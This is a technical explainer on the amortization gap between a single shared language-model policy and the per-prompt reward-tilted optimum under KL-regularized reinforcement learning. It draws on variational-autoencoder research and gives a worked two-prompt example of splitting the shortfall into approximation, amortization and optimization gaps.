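# The amortization gap between one shared language model policy and the separate reward-tilted optimum of each prompt

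## The separate optimum for each prompt

In language model training, the amortization gap is the loss that arises because a single network has to answer every prompt. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from a reference model has a known ideal solution, which is a separate probability distribution over responses for each prompt. A real model has to approximate all of these distributions at once. Measuring the gap requires an exact description of these distributions.

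### The objective

A language model takes a text prompt x and produces a response y one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a distribution π(y|x) over all possible responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, this mapping from prompts to distributions is called a policy.

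Training starts from a reference model π_ref that already writes fluent text. A reward function r(x,y) scores each response y to a prompt x. The score may come from a second network that predicts human preferences, or from a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the setting as a contextual bandit, in which a prompt arrives from a fixed distribution, the policy produces one complete response, and that response receives a single numerical reward.

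Maximizing the average reward alone has an awkward optimum. If one response scores highest, the best policy produces that response and nothing else. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse follows from the objective itself and would occur even with a perfect reward function. The usual correction is a charge for moving away from the reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

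KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

which is the average, over responses that p generates, of the log of how much more probable p makes them than q does. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The objective is then

J(π) = E_x[ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x,y) − β KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)) ],

where E_x averages over prompts and β is the price of drift: each nat of departure from the reference model costs β units of reward.

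### The tilted target and the cost of missing it

The bracket for one prompt does not depend on any other prompt. If the policy could assign any distribution to any prompt, which no real network can do, the distribution chosen for a cooking question would not constrain the one chosen for an algebra problem. Solving each prompt separately would then give the best average.

For a single prompt x, define

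π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Putting this expression into the bracket makes the reference model cancel:

E_π r − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and the objective's value there is β log Z(x). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula differently, using a Lagrange multiplier for the condition that the probabilities sum to one.

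This distribution, the tilted target, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If one response scores higher than another by β, the tilt raises its relative odds by a factor of e, about 2.7. Sampling from the tilted target is hard because Z(x) sums over every text the model could write.

Averaging over prompts and subtracting from the optimum gives the identity on which everything later depends:

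J(π*) − J(π) = β E_x KL(π(·|x)‖π*(·|x)).

Any shortfall in the objective equals β times an average KL divergence to the tilted targets. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the single-prompt version. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to tasks with many successive decisions, where the shortfall is β times the discounted sum of the divergences at the states the policy visits. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the identity also covers restricted policies, so within any set of candidates, the policy with the highest J has the smallest divergence to the target.

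KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(π‖π*), the reverse KL, averages over the policy's own responses. It heavily penalizes responses that are improbable under the target, but only lightly penalizes the loss of good responses that the policy has stopped producing. The forward KL, KL(π*‖π), averages over the target's responses and has the opposite bias. If the target splits its probability evenly between two responses, a policy that always gives the first has a reverse KL of log 2, about 0.7 nats, and an infinite forward KL. A policy that splits its probability evenly among those two and a third that the target never produces has a forward KL of only 0.4 nats and an infinite reverse KL. Reinforcement learning uses the reverse KL because it can be estimated from samples of the policy being trained. Estimating the forward KL requires samples from the target, or other samples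 reweighted to approximate it.

Because the identity multiplies the divergence by β, a policy can be far from its target and lose almost nothing in the objective when β is small. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1, that the target spreads nearly all its probability evenly over 1,000 correct responses, and that the policy always returns the same one of them. The divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. This lowers the objective by 0.07 at β = 0.01 and by 0.007 at β = 0.001, which is less than the policy would lose by answering wrongly one time in a hundred. Dymetman gives a more general result for two policies that are always correct. As β goes to zero, the difference in J vanishes, while the difference in their divergences to the target approaches a constant. A training curve that has flattened near the maximum of J is therefore weak evidence that the policy resembles its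 target.

### What one β asks of different prompts

With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the target has a closed form. Write A for the reference model's success rate on a prompt and λ for 1/β. The tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^λ before rescaling, so Dymetman obtains

target success = A e^λ / (1 − A + A e^λ).

The tilt multiplies the odds of success by e^λ on every prompt. At λ = 2.2 (β of about 0.45), that factor is about 9, so odds of 1 to 9 become even, even odds become 9 to 1, and odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1.

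| Reference success A | Target success | Gain in points | KL from reference to reach the target (nats) | Z(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 50% | 40 | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| 50% | about 90% | 40 | 0.37 | 5.0 |
| 90% | about 99% | 9 | 0.07 | 8.2 |

A single β therefore requires a large change on the first prompt and a slight one on the third. Conversely, reaching a 90% success rate requires a λ of 4.4 on the first prompt, 2.2 on the second and 0 on the third. Dymetman calculated these figures for reference models of different strength, but the same arithmetic applies to prompts of different difficulty under one reference model.

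On a very hard prompt where the reference model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the target at λ = 2.2 succeeds slightly less than once in a hundred. A trained model that fails on such a prompt may closely match its optimum, so low accuracy alone does not show a gap. Measuring the gap requires comparing the policy with the target for that prompt.

The tilt does not change the relative probabilities of correct responses. If one valid proof is three times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also three times as likely under the target. As β goes to zero, the probability of wrong responses goes to zero, and the target approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Its distance from the reference model is finite and equals −log A, or 2.3 nats when A is 10%. However, the filtered model cannot be used directly as the goal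 of reverse-KL training, because it gives wrong responses zero probability, while a standard language model gives every text some probability. The reverse KL is therefore infinite for all such policies and cannot rank them.

Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the tilted target is the posterior. Training by reinforcement learning is then variational inference, which searches a family of tractable distributions for the one closest to a posterior. On this reading, training can fail because the reward defines the wrong posterior or because the network approximates the right one badly. The amortization gap is a failure of the second kind. They concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and does not explain why average reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence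 in earlier experiments.

### Training that departs from the formula

The derivation assumes a fixed reference model, an explicit KL penalty and a reward that does not change during training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) presents the tilt as the ideal optimum of two standard methods for learning from human preferences, but calls the claim that training reaches it a simplifying assumption. Current training recipes often break the derivation's conditions. Huang and colleagues find little consensus among leading open models even on which objective to optimize.

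Many developers have dropped the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes removing it as common practice and finds that training without it neither became unstable nor over-optimized the reward. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because two GPUs could not hold both the policy and a reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the strength of the penalty by domain, and the penalty may be weak or absent for mathematics. At β = 0 the tilted target no longer exists. Under a binary reward, every policy that is always correct is then optimal, so a shortfall in reward no longer measures distance to a single target policy.

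The practice is not universal. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, compares runs with and without the penalty and keeps a small one because the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) fell sharply without it. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made a baseline method collapse when rewards were sparse. That penalty, however, measured drift from the policy that had generated the latest batch of responses, so it stabilized training without defining a fixed target.

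Other recipes keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the latest policy. Huang and colleagues show that if every stage reached its optimum exactly, t stages would multiply the original reference probabilities by exp(t r/β), giving the same tilted target as a single run with penalty weight β/t. Real stages fall short of their optima, and each new target inherits the errors of the policy before it. With no reference model, the target changes at every update. For binary rewards, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) identifies this target as the current policy conditioned on the response being correct.

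Normalizing rewards within each prompt also changes the target, though less visibly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) credits this step with steadier training. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the target, because a constant shared by all responses to a prompt cancels against Z(x). Dividing by the standard deviation σ replaces λ with λ/σ, so the strength of the tilt differs from prompt to prompt. For a binary reward, σ is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time, so the tilt is about five times as strong on very hard and very easy prompts as on those the policy solves half the time. The strength also changes during training, because σ depends on the current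 policy.

*Olmo 3* omits the division by σ to avoid this bias, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* also subtracts only the mean. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sorts the main variants by this choice: GRPO divides by σ, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO changes which prompts contribute to the update. Reweighting prompts would not change any prompt's separate optimum, so it matters only when the prompts share a network.

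Some pipelines end with a stage that has no reward tilt. The final model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) learns from more than ten expert models by minimizing the reverse KL to their output distributions on its own responses. Each expert has gone through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also uses this kind of distillation after reinforcement learning. In this last stage, an expert's distribution replaces the tilted target, but one network still has to match a different distribution on each prompt.

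## Amortized inference and where the gap was first described

The term "amortization gap" comes from variational inference, which is how Korbak and colleagues describe KL-regularized training. Researchers in that field defined the gap, measured it and worked out when a network can close it.

### One set of parameters per data point

Many statistical models explain an observation x by a hidden cause z, called a latent variable. For a picture of a handwritten digit, z might be a short list of numbers that encode which digit it is and how it slants. The model specifies a prior p(z) over causes and a likelihood p(x|z) of the observation given each cause. Inference means computing the posterior p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x), the distribution over causes given the observation. The denominator p(x) is the sum of p(z) p(x|z) over every possible z. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural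 Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) explains that a computer can calculate this sum by enumeration when z takes a modest number of discrete values. The sum is generally intractable when z is a continuous vector and a neural network defines the likelihood.

Variational inference avoids the sum by searching a family of simple distributions q(z), often Gaussians in which the coordinates of z are independent, for the member with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior. The search does not require p(x), because

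log p(x) = L(q) + KL(q(z)‖p(z|x)), with L(q) = E_q[ log p(x,z) − log q(z) ].

The left side does not depend on q, so every increase in L, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), reduces the divergence by the same amount. Dividing the identity for one prompt's KL-regularized objective by β gives the same equation, with the prompt as the data point, the response as the latent variable and Z(x) as p(x).

Classical variational inference gives every data point its own parameters. A Gaussian over 50 independent coordinates needs 50 means and 50 variances, so the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, need six million parameters. Every new image requires a new search for its parameters.

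### A network that predicts the parameters

Amortized inference trains one function, usually a neural network, to do all of these searches. The function takes a data point and outputs the parameters of that point's approximate posterior. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), which two research groups published in 2014, this network is the encoder. A second network, the decoder, maps z back to an observation and so defines the likelihood. Training adjusts both networks to raise the average ELBO over the dataset.

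Amortized inference saves a lot of computation. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) reports that the encoder of a VAE trained on MNIST processed a batch of 1,024 images in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the inference problem for each image from scratch, to the same quality, took about 8 seconds for the batch. Training repeats this step at every iteration, so a run that takes hours with the encoder can take a month without it.

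The cost of sharing shows in the position of a maximum. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning*, write the two problems side by side:

separate parameters: E_x[ max_ψ L(x, q_ψ) ]

shared encoder: max_φ E_x[ L(x, q_φ(·|x)) ]

The first line uses the best parameters ψ for each data point. The second uses one set of weights φ for all data points, chosen to give the best average. The second value can never exceed the first, and the difference is the amortization gap.

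Wu and colleagues, like many later papers, credit the term amortization to Gershman and Goodman's *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2014). *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) had already used the phrase "amortized inference" and proposed computing in advance what many related inference problems have in common. Gershman and Goodman hypothesized that people store the answer to one question and reuse it in the next. They told 146 participants that an enemy was bribing a hierarchy of officers and asked how likely particular officers were to defect. When a simpler question came first, each participant's answer to it correlated with their answer to a harder question that contained the simpler one (a correlation of 0.28). The correlation disappeared when the simpler question came second.

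Reuse can also produce systematic errors. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) treat human judgment as a shared recognition model that adapts to the mix of questions it receives. In their account, this adaptation explains why people sometimes give too little weight to new data and sometimes too little to prior knowledge. They could control both errors in their experiment by changing the mix of questions.

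### Splitting the shortfall in two

An encoder's output can miss the posterior because of an approximation gap, an amortization gap, or both. An approximation gap arises when the chosen family of distributions doesn't include the posterior. For example, if the posterior is a Gaussian over two coordinates with a correlation of 0.9, the best Gaussian with independent coordinates has a reverse KL of 0.83 nats, even when fitted to that data point alone. An amortization gap arises when the encoder doesn't output the best member of the family for each data point. Suppose two data points have posteriors with variance 1 and means of +1 and −1, and a crude encoder gives both the same output. A Gaussian could match either posterior exactly, but the best single Gaussian for both is centered on zero and has a reverse KL of 0.5 nats from each.

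Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, introduced this decomposition. Write q for the encoder's output on a data point and q* for the best member of the same family for that point alone. Then

log p(x) − L(q) = [ log p(x) − L(q*) ] + [ L(q*) − L(q) ].

The left side is the inference gap, which equals KL(q‖p(z|x)). The first bracket is the approximation gap and the second is the amortization gap. Because q comes from a trained encoder rather than the best possible one, the second bracket also includes any error left by incomplete training, which a finer division would count as an optimization gap.

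Measuring the two gaps requires L(q), L(q*) and log p(x). The encoder gives L(q) directly. To find L(q*), Cremer and colleagues discarded the encoder's output and optimized the parameters of q separately for each data point, using gradient ascent until the ELBO stopped improving. They estimated log p(x) with two computationally intensive sampling methods, both of which give lower bounds, and kept the higher result. On simulated data, they found that the tighter method's error was within 0.1 nats for the two simpler datasets and within 1 nat for the hardest. Optimizing each data point separately took so much computation that the evaluation covered only 1,000 images from each of the simpler datasets and 100 from the hardest.

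The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a simplified version of CIFAR-10 (color photographs). For each one, they trained a model with independent Gaussians and a model with a more flexible family, which passes Gaussian samples through further learned transformations. The gaps, in nats on training images, were:

| Dataset | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization share |
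|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 49% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 73% |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 96% |

The amortization gap was about half of the total gap on the easiest dataset and most of it on the hardest. Increasing the encoder from 200 to 500 hidden units per layer reduced the amortization gap for the Gaussian family from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. For the flexible family, it fell from 1.41 to 0.75 on MNIST and from 4.66 to 3.76 on Fashion-MNIST. The approximation gap barely changed on MNIST and rose slightly on Fashion-MNIST.

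These runs also trained new decoders, so the posteriors differed from run to run. A further experiment avoided this by freezing one MNIST decoder and training new encoders for it. The new encoders had no hidden layers, to exaggerate the amortization gap. Switching from Gaussian outputs to a flexible family reduced the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 nats and the amortization gap from 43.22 to 12.86 nats. About 95% of the improvement came from the amortization gap, even though the flexible family was meant to help by fitting complicated posteriors. Its transformations have their own learned weights, which in effect enlarge the encoder. A change that seems to address one gap can therefore mainly reduce the other, and the two have to be measured separately to tell which one it reduced.

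A VAE's decoder trains together with its encoder, which limits how far these proportions carry over to language models. Joint training lets the posterior shift towards shapes that the encoder's family can express. On MNIST, the best independent Gaussian fell 1.43 nats short in the model trained with such Gaussians, but 24.6 nats short in the model trained with the flexible family. The tilted target cannot shift in this way, because it is completely determined by a fixed reference model and reward. The small approximation gaps in the table are therefore weak evidence that a policy's approximation gap would also be small.

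Images outside the training set add another source of error. On Fashion-MNIST, the approximation gap was about the same for training and validation images, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. A model with an enlarged encoder had a clearly lower ELBO on validation images than a model with the flexible family, although the two modeled those images almost equally well. The extra capacity had improved the encoder's inference mainly on the training images.

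### When a shared function can close the gap

Cremer and colleagues found that larger encoders have smaller gaps, but whether a large enough encoder has no gap depends on what it receives as input. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, compare a shared function with a method that fits a separate factor q_n to each latent variable z_n. The shared function can match the separate fits only if it maps every x_n to the best parameters for z_n. No such function exists if two identical data points need different parameters, however large the network is.

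Their theorem identifies the models for which the function exists. Let g stand for quantities common to the whole dataset. The function is guaranteed to exist if the model has the form

p(g) ∏_n p(z_n|g) p(x_n|z_n, g),

so that each latent variable connects only to its own observation and to g. Conversely, this is the only pattern of dependencies that guarantees it for every choice of distributions, although individual models with other patterns can escape through special symmetries. The condition concerns the amortization gap alone. A function that satisfies it reproduces the best separate factors, including their approximation gap.

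Under the theorem, the other observations can still influence each answer. In one example, x_n equals g plus a multiple of z_n plus noise, and the best estimate of z_n is proportional to x_n minus the average of all observations. That average is the same for every data point, so a straight line can account for it in its intercept. Three learned numbers (a slope, an intercept and a variance) therefore close the gap for any number of observations. With 10,000 observations, the shared function also converged about ten times faster than the separate fits.

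Other models require a network that takes more than one observation as input. Margossian and Blei construct a time series in which z_n depends on the previous observation x_{n−1}, so two data points with the same x_n but different predecessors have different best answers. A network that received only x_n left a gap even with 20 units per layer, while one that received both observations closed it with four. In a hidden Markov model, where each latent state depends on the state before it, every observation affects every state to a different degree. Margossian and Blei prove that for some of these models, no function closes the gap unless it takes the entire dataset as input. Supplying the entire dataset closes the gap only because the method then amounts to fitting each factor separately.

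If a suitable function exists, the network need not grow with the data. For a generative model of 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, an encoder with 64 units per layer reached the same ELBO as separate parameters for every image. However, training does not always find good weights, even when they exist. In a nonlinear example, the shared function was more sensitive to the random seed than the separate fits, and some runs had not converged after 20,000 iterations. As an informal test, Margossian and Blei suggest training the shared function, then continuing to optimize each data point's parameters separately. If the result improves, the function may not be expressive enough, or the optimizer may have stopped at a poor local solution.

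If the reference model is fixed and the reward depends only on the prompt and the response, the prompt determines the tilted target. A policy that takes the whole prompt as input therefore has the information it needs, and any gap comes from limits of the network or its training.

A network can still discard information it has received. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) analyzes a case where this loss can be calculated exactly. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from n measured points, with a formula for both the prediction and its uncertainty, but the computation time grows with the cube of n. A neural process learns to imitate the result in time proportional to n. It encodes each point separately, averages the codes, and feeds the average to a network that outputs a Gaussian over a latent variable. In Young's setting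 the true posterior is also Gaussian, so there is no approximation gap and the whole shortfall comes from amortization.

The averaging step causes the loss. The posterior's uncertainty depends on averages of products of the features, which can't be determined from the average of the features alone. In Young's smallest example, the features average to zero both for measurements at 0.10 and 0.90 and for measurements at 0.45 and 0.55. The correct posterior variance is 0.30 for the first pair, which is spread out and informative, and 0.94 for the second. The network has to give both pairs the same variance, even with more layers after the averaging step, and Young puts the average loss from this compromise at 0.10 nats.

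With d features, the average supplies d numbers, but the posterior covariance has d(d+1)/2 free entries. Averaging the products of features as well supplies the missing information. The measured gap then shrinks roughly with 1/n² instead of 1/n, though it does not reach exactly zero. In an example with three features and 50 measurements, this change reduced the gap from 0.0082 to 0.0016 nats. With 500 measurements, the gap fell from 0.0014 to 0.000028 nats, a factor of 50. The benefit depends on how much the missing statistics affect the posterior. With eight features, most of which had little influence on it, the two summaries performed equally well.

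### Policy networks as amortized optimizers

Reinforcement learning researchers had used amortization for decades without calling it that. A robot controller could find the best action by solving a new optimization problem in every state, but it usually has to act too quickly for that. Amos writes that the field almost always replaces this repeated optimization with a learned policy.

Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, make the connection to variational inference explicit. They consider continuous control, where an action is a vector of numbers such as the torques on a robot's joints. For a state s, the objective is

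J(π; s) = E_{a∼π} Q(s,a) − β KL(π(·|s)‖p(·|s)),

where Q estimates the future value of taking action a in state s, and p is a prior over actions. This has the form of the language model objective, with the state in place of the prompt and the action in place of the response. If p is uniform, the KL penalty becomes a bonus for entropy. In principle, one could maximize J in each state by adjusting the mean and variance of a Gaussian over actions. A policy network outputs the mean and variance directly, so with an entropy or KL penalty it plays the same part as the encoder of a VAE.

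The amortization gap in a state s is then J(π̂; s) − J(π_φ; s), where π_φ is the network's output and π̂ is the best distribution of the same parametric form for that state. If the form is Gaussian, π̂ is the best Gaussian, and any loss from restricting the policy to Gaussians is part of the approximation gap.

The experiments used soft actor-critic on simulated robots that run, hop and walk. The prior was uniform, so the experiments tested the entropy bonus rather than a penalty for leaving a learned reference model. To estimate the gap, Marino and colleagues took 100 states that the policy visited and improved the network's mean and variance for each with 100 steps of gradient ascent on J. The results are approximate because J relied on learned estimates of Q, which tend to be too high.

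The gaps were small relative to the objective, and applying 50 extra optimization steps to the trained network's output in each state during evaluation did not noticeably change the reward. Accurate optimization mattered more during training. The comparison method gave the network the gradient of J and had it revise its output five times before acting. This method estimated J with its own Q networks, so its gaps are not strictly comparable with those of the ordinary policy, but they were smaller on average in every environment. Its reward matched or exceeded the ordinary policy's in every environment, over five random seeds. In runs with one, two or five revisions per step, more revisions generally gave a smaller gap and a higher reward.

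Marino and colleagues attribute the contrast to exploration. An agent learns from the actions it tries, so a policy slightly suboptimal in each state collects less data from the regions where its value estimates are highest. This shortfall builds up over training, and optimizing the finished policy's outputs at evaluation cannot recover data the agent never collected.

Part of the gain came from a second effect of the revisions. Starting from different random points, the revised policy could settle on different good actions in the same state, while a single Gaussian covers only one region. To separate the two effects, the experimenters gave an ordinary policy network a more flexible output distribution with several peaks. This removed the difference in reward on the hopping and walking robots, so having only one peak probably explains most of the deficit there. On the running robot, a substantial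 difference remained, and early in training the flexible policy still had a larger amortization gap than the revised one.

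## The gap defined for a language model

Marino and colleagues could define an amortization gap for robot controllers because each policy output was a Gaussian, so "the best Gaussian for this state" had a clear meaning. A language model assigns probabilities to whole texts, and this distribution has no such simple form. To apply the definition to language models, we must first define what "the best distribution for this prompt" means for a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models.

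### From data points to prompts

Most terms have a direct counterpart. Below, J_x is the KL-regularized objective for prompt x alone, so J is the average of J_x over prompts.

| Variational autoencoder | KL-regularized language model |
|---|---|
| Data point x | Prompt x |
| Latent variable z | Response y |
| Prior p(z) | Reference model π_ref(y\|x) |
| Likelihood p(x\|z) | exp(r(x,y)/β) |
| Evidence p(x) | Partition function Z(x) |
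| Posterior p(z\|x) | Tilted target π*(y\|x) |
| Encoder q_φ(z\|x) | Shared policy π_θ(y\|x) |
| ELBO for x | J_x / β |
| Parameters chosen for one data point | Weights chosen for one prompt |

The analogy with a VAE is imperfect. A VAE has the same prior for every data point, and its posteriors shift during training, whereas the reference model gives each prompt its own prior and stays fixed. The policy normally has the same architecture as the reference model and starts training from its weights, so these initial weights produce every prior exactly. If the reward were constant on each prompt, the tilted targets would equal these priors and the policy would start with no gap. Sharing weights across prompts can therefore create a gap only because of the tilt. A VAE's encoder starts from random weights and has no such guarantee.

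The factor exp(r/β) is also not a true likelihood. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt rescales Z(x) without changing the target, so Z(x) can't rank prompts by how well the model explains them, the way p(x) can rank data points. The gaps don't change, because they depend only on divergences from the target.

A language model differs from a VAE most importantly in its family of distributions. A VAE's encoder outputs a short list of numbers, and the form of the distribution is fixed in advance. A transformer computes a new set of next-token probabilities after every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token responses, each with its own probability. If the family were all distributions over responses, the best member for each prompt would be the tilted target itself. The approximation gap would then always be zero, and even a network that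 failed on a single prompt in isolation would have an "amortization" gap.

It is more useful to define the best distribution for prompt x as the one that the same architecture produces when its weights are optimized for x alone. The distance between this distribution and the target is the approximation gap. Korbak and colleagues note that such a gap can exist, because the posterior may lie outside the class of distributions that a parametric language model can represent. Their analysis covers a single distribution over texts, without prompts, so it does not address the effect of sharing weights across prompts.

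### Three parts of the shortfall

Write D_x(θ) for KL(π_θ(·|x)‖π*(·|x)), the reverse KL on prompt x when the network has weights θ, and θ̂ for the weights that training found. The total shortfall is J(π*) − J(π_θ̂) = β E_x D_x(θ̂), and it splits into

approximation gap = β E_x min_θ D_x(θ)

amortization gap = β [ min_θ E_x D_x(θ) − E_x min_θ D_x(θ) ]

optimization gap = β [ E_x D_x(θ̂) − min_θ E_x D_x(θ) ].

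If no weights reach a minimum exactly, the definition uses the lowest value they can approach. The three gaps are nonnegative, and they add up to the total because the intermediate quantities cancel. As in a VAE, the amortization gap is the difference between the optimum of an average and the average of separate optima, except that the optima here are minima instead of maxima.

The amortization gap is zero when a single set of weights is best for every prompt. Margossian and Blei call the corresponding task in variational inference the amortization interpolation problem, because one function has to pass through the best parameters of every data point. Such a function exists for a language model because the prompt determines the tilted target, but it is not known whether the transformer's weights can express it.

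The gap also depends on the mix of prompts, because E_x weights each prompt by its frequency. A training set with one prompt has no amortization gap by definition.

The amortization gap that Cremer and colleagues measured combines the last two gaps. Later authors often use the term in this broader sense. *Pseudo-Encoded Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) attributes the amortization gap to both an encoder's limited capacity and difficulties during training. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) attributes it to how well the amortized search succeeds. Longer training can shrink the optimization gap, but shrinking the amortization gap in the narrower sense requires a different network or a different set of prompts.

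The combined amortization and optimization gap is easier to estimate than either part alone. Since J_x = β log Z(x) − β D_x, the partition function Z(x) cancels when two policies are compared on the same prompt. An experimenter can therefore fine-tune a copy of the trained model on one prompt and measure the rise in J_x using only rewards and log-probabilities. Estimating the approximation gap also requires an estimate of Z(x). Separating amortization from optimization requires the best shared weights, which nobody can compute for a large network. A longer training run gives an upper bound on min_θ E_x D_x(θ), and fine-tuning on single prompts gives an upper bound on E_x min_θ D_x(θ), so the difference between the two estimates can be too high or too low.

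### Two prompts and one parameter

A small example isolates the amortization gap. Two equally common prompts each allow two answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of one half. The reward for A is 2β higher than the reward for B on the first prompt and β lower on the second. The policy has a single parameter, a logit s, and answers A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) on both prompts.

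The targets have logits of 2 and −1, or probabilities of 0.881 and 0.269 for A. For a policy of this form, the average reverse KL is smallest when s equals the average of the target logits, which is 0.5. The best shared policy therefore answers A with probability 0.622 on both prompts.

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A minus reward of B | 2β | −β | 0.5β |
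| Target probability of A | 0.881 | 0.269 | – |
| Probability of A at s = 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.622 | – |
| Reverse KL at s = 0.5 (nats) | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.246 |
| Reverse KL at s = 0 (nats) | 0.434 | 0.120 | 0.277 |

The shortfall is 0.246β, and all of it is the amortization gap. The approximation gap is zero because s = 2 matches the first target exactly and s = −1 matches the second. The optimization gap is zero because no other shared value of s does better.

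Calculating the objective directly gives the same result. If B always earns zero reward, the average J is 0.527β for the two targets, 0.281β for the best shared policy, and 0.250β for the reference model. A perfectly trained shared policy therefore gains 0.031β over the reference model, about 11% of the possible 0.277β.

On the second prompt, the reward favors B, but training raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.622 and more than doubles the distance to the target. Someone who examined only that prompt might suspect a faulty reward or optimizer, although both are perfect in this example.

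Suppose training stopped before s moved from zero. The shortfall would be 0.277β, of which 0.246β is amortization and 0.031β is optimization. A measurement like that of Cremer and colleagues would count all 0.277β as amortization. The optimization gap can't be negative on average, but it can be on a single prompt. Here it is negative on the second prompt, because the untrained policy is closer to that prompt's target than the best shared policy is.

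The split of the shortfall into approximation and amortization also depends on which weights count as available. Suppose the network could not produce a logit above 1. The best shared policy and its total shortfall would stay the same, but the first prompt could no longer reach its target even with its own weights. About 0.041β of the shortfall would become approximation, leaving 0.205β as amortization. The same issue arises when developers freeze most of a model and train only a small set of added weights. Any measurement of the gap has to specify whether fitting a single prompt may change all the model's weights or only the added ones.

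A policy with a separate logit for each prompt would have no gap in this example. The output of a real transformer can depend on the prompt, so the example is an extreme case.

### Unseen prompts and wrong rewards

A policy that matches its targets on the training prompts can still miss them on new prompts. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (Zhang, Hayes and Barber, 2022) distinguishes this failure from the amortization gap, which is already present on the training data.

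They trained a VAE on black-and-white MNIST digits for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Its performance kept improving on the training images but got worse on the test images. To find the cause, they froze the decoder at various stages of training and retrained the encoder on the test images. With the retrained encoder, test performance stayed nearly constant across these stages, so overfitting in the encoder had caused most of the decline. The retrained encoder still shared its weights across all test images, so the comparison isolates the error from poor generalization and does not remove the error from sharing weights.

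The generalization loss can be large. Zhang and colleagues froze the decoder and continued training the encoder on an equal mix of real and model-generated images. This lowered the negative ELBO on test digits from 0.200 to 0.187 bits per pixel, a reduction of about 7 nats per image. That reduction is several times the amortization gap Cremer and colleagues found on MNIST training images, although the two studies used different networks and training.

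In the three-way split, where a generalization failure is counted depends on which prompts E_x averages over. If E_x covers every prompt that users might send, a failure on unseen prompts is part of the optimization gap, because training on a finite sample picked weights that are not the best for the whole distribution. If E_x covers only the training prompts, the failure is an additional loss outside the split. Enlarging the network can reduce the amortization gap on the training prompts but worsen generalization. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) agrees that too little encoder capacity increases the amortization gap on training data, but argues that too much harms generalization, and proposes deliberately restricting the encoder.

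All three gaps measure distance to the optimum for the learned reward. An error in the reward model changes that optimum, so all three gaps can be zero even when the model behaves in ways people don't want.

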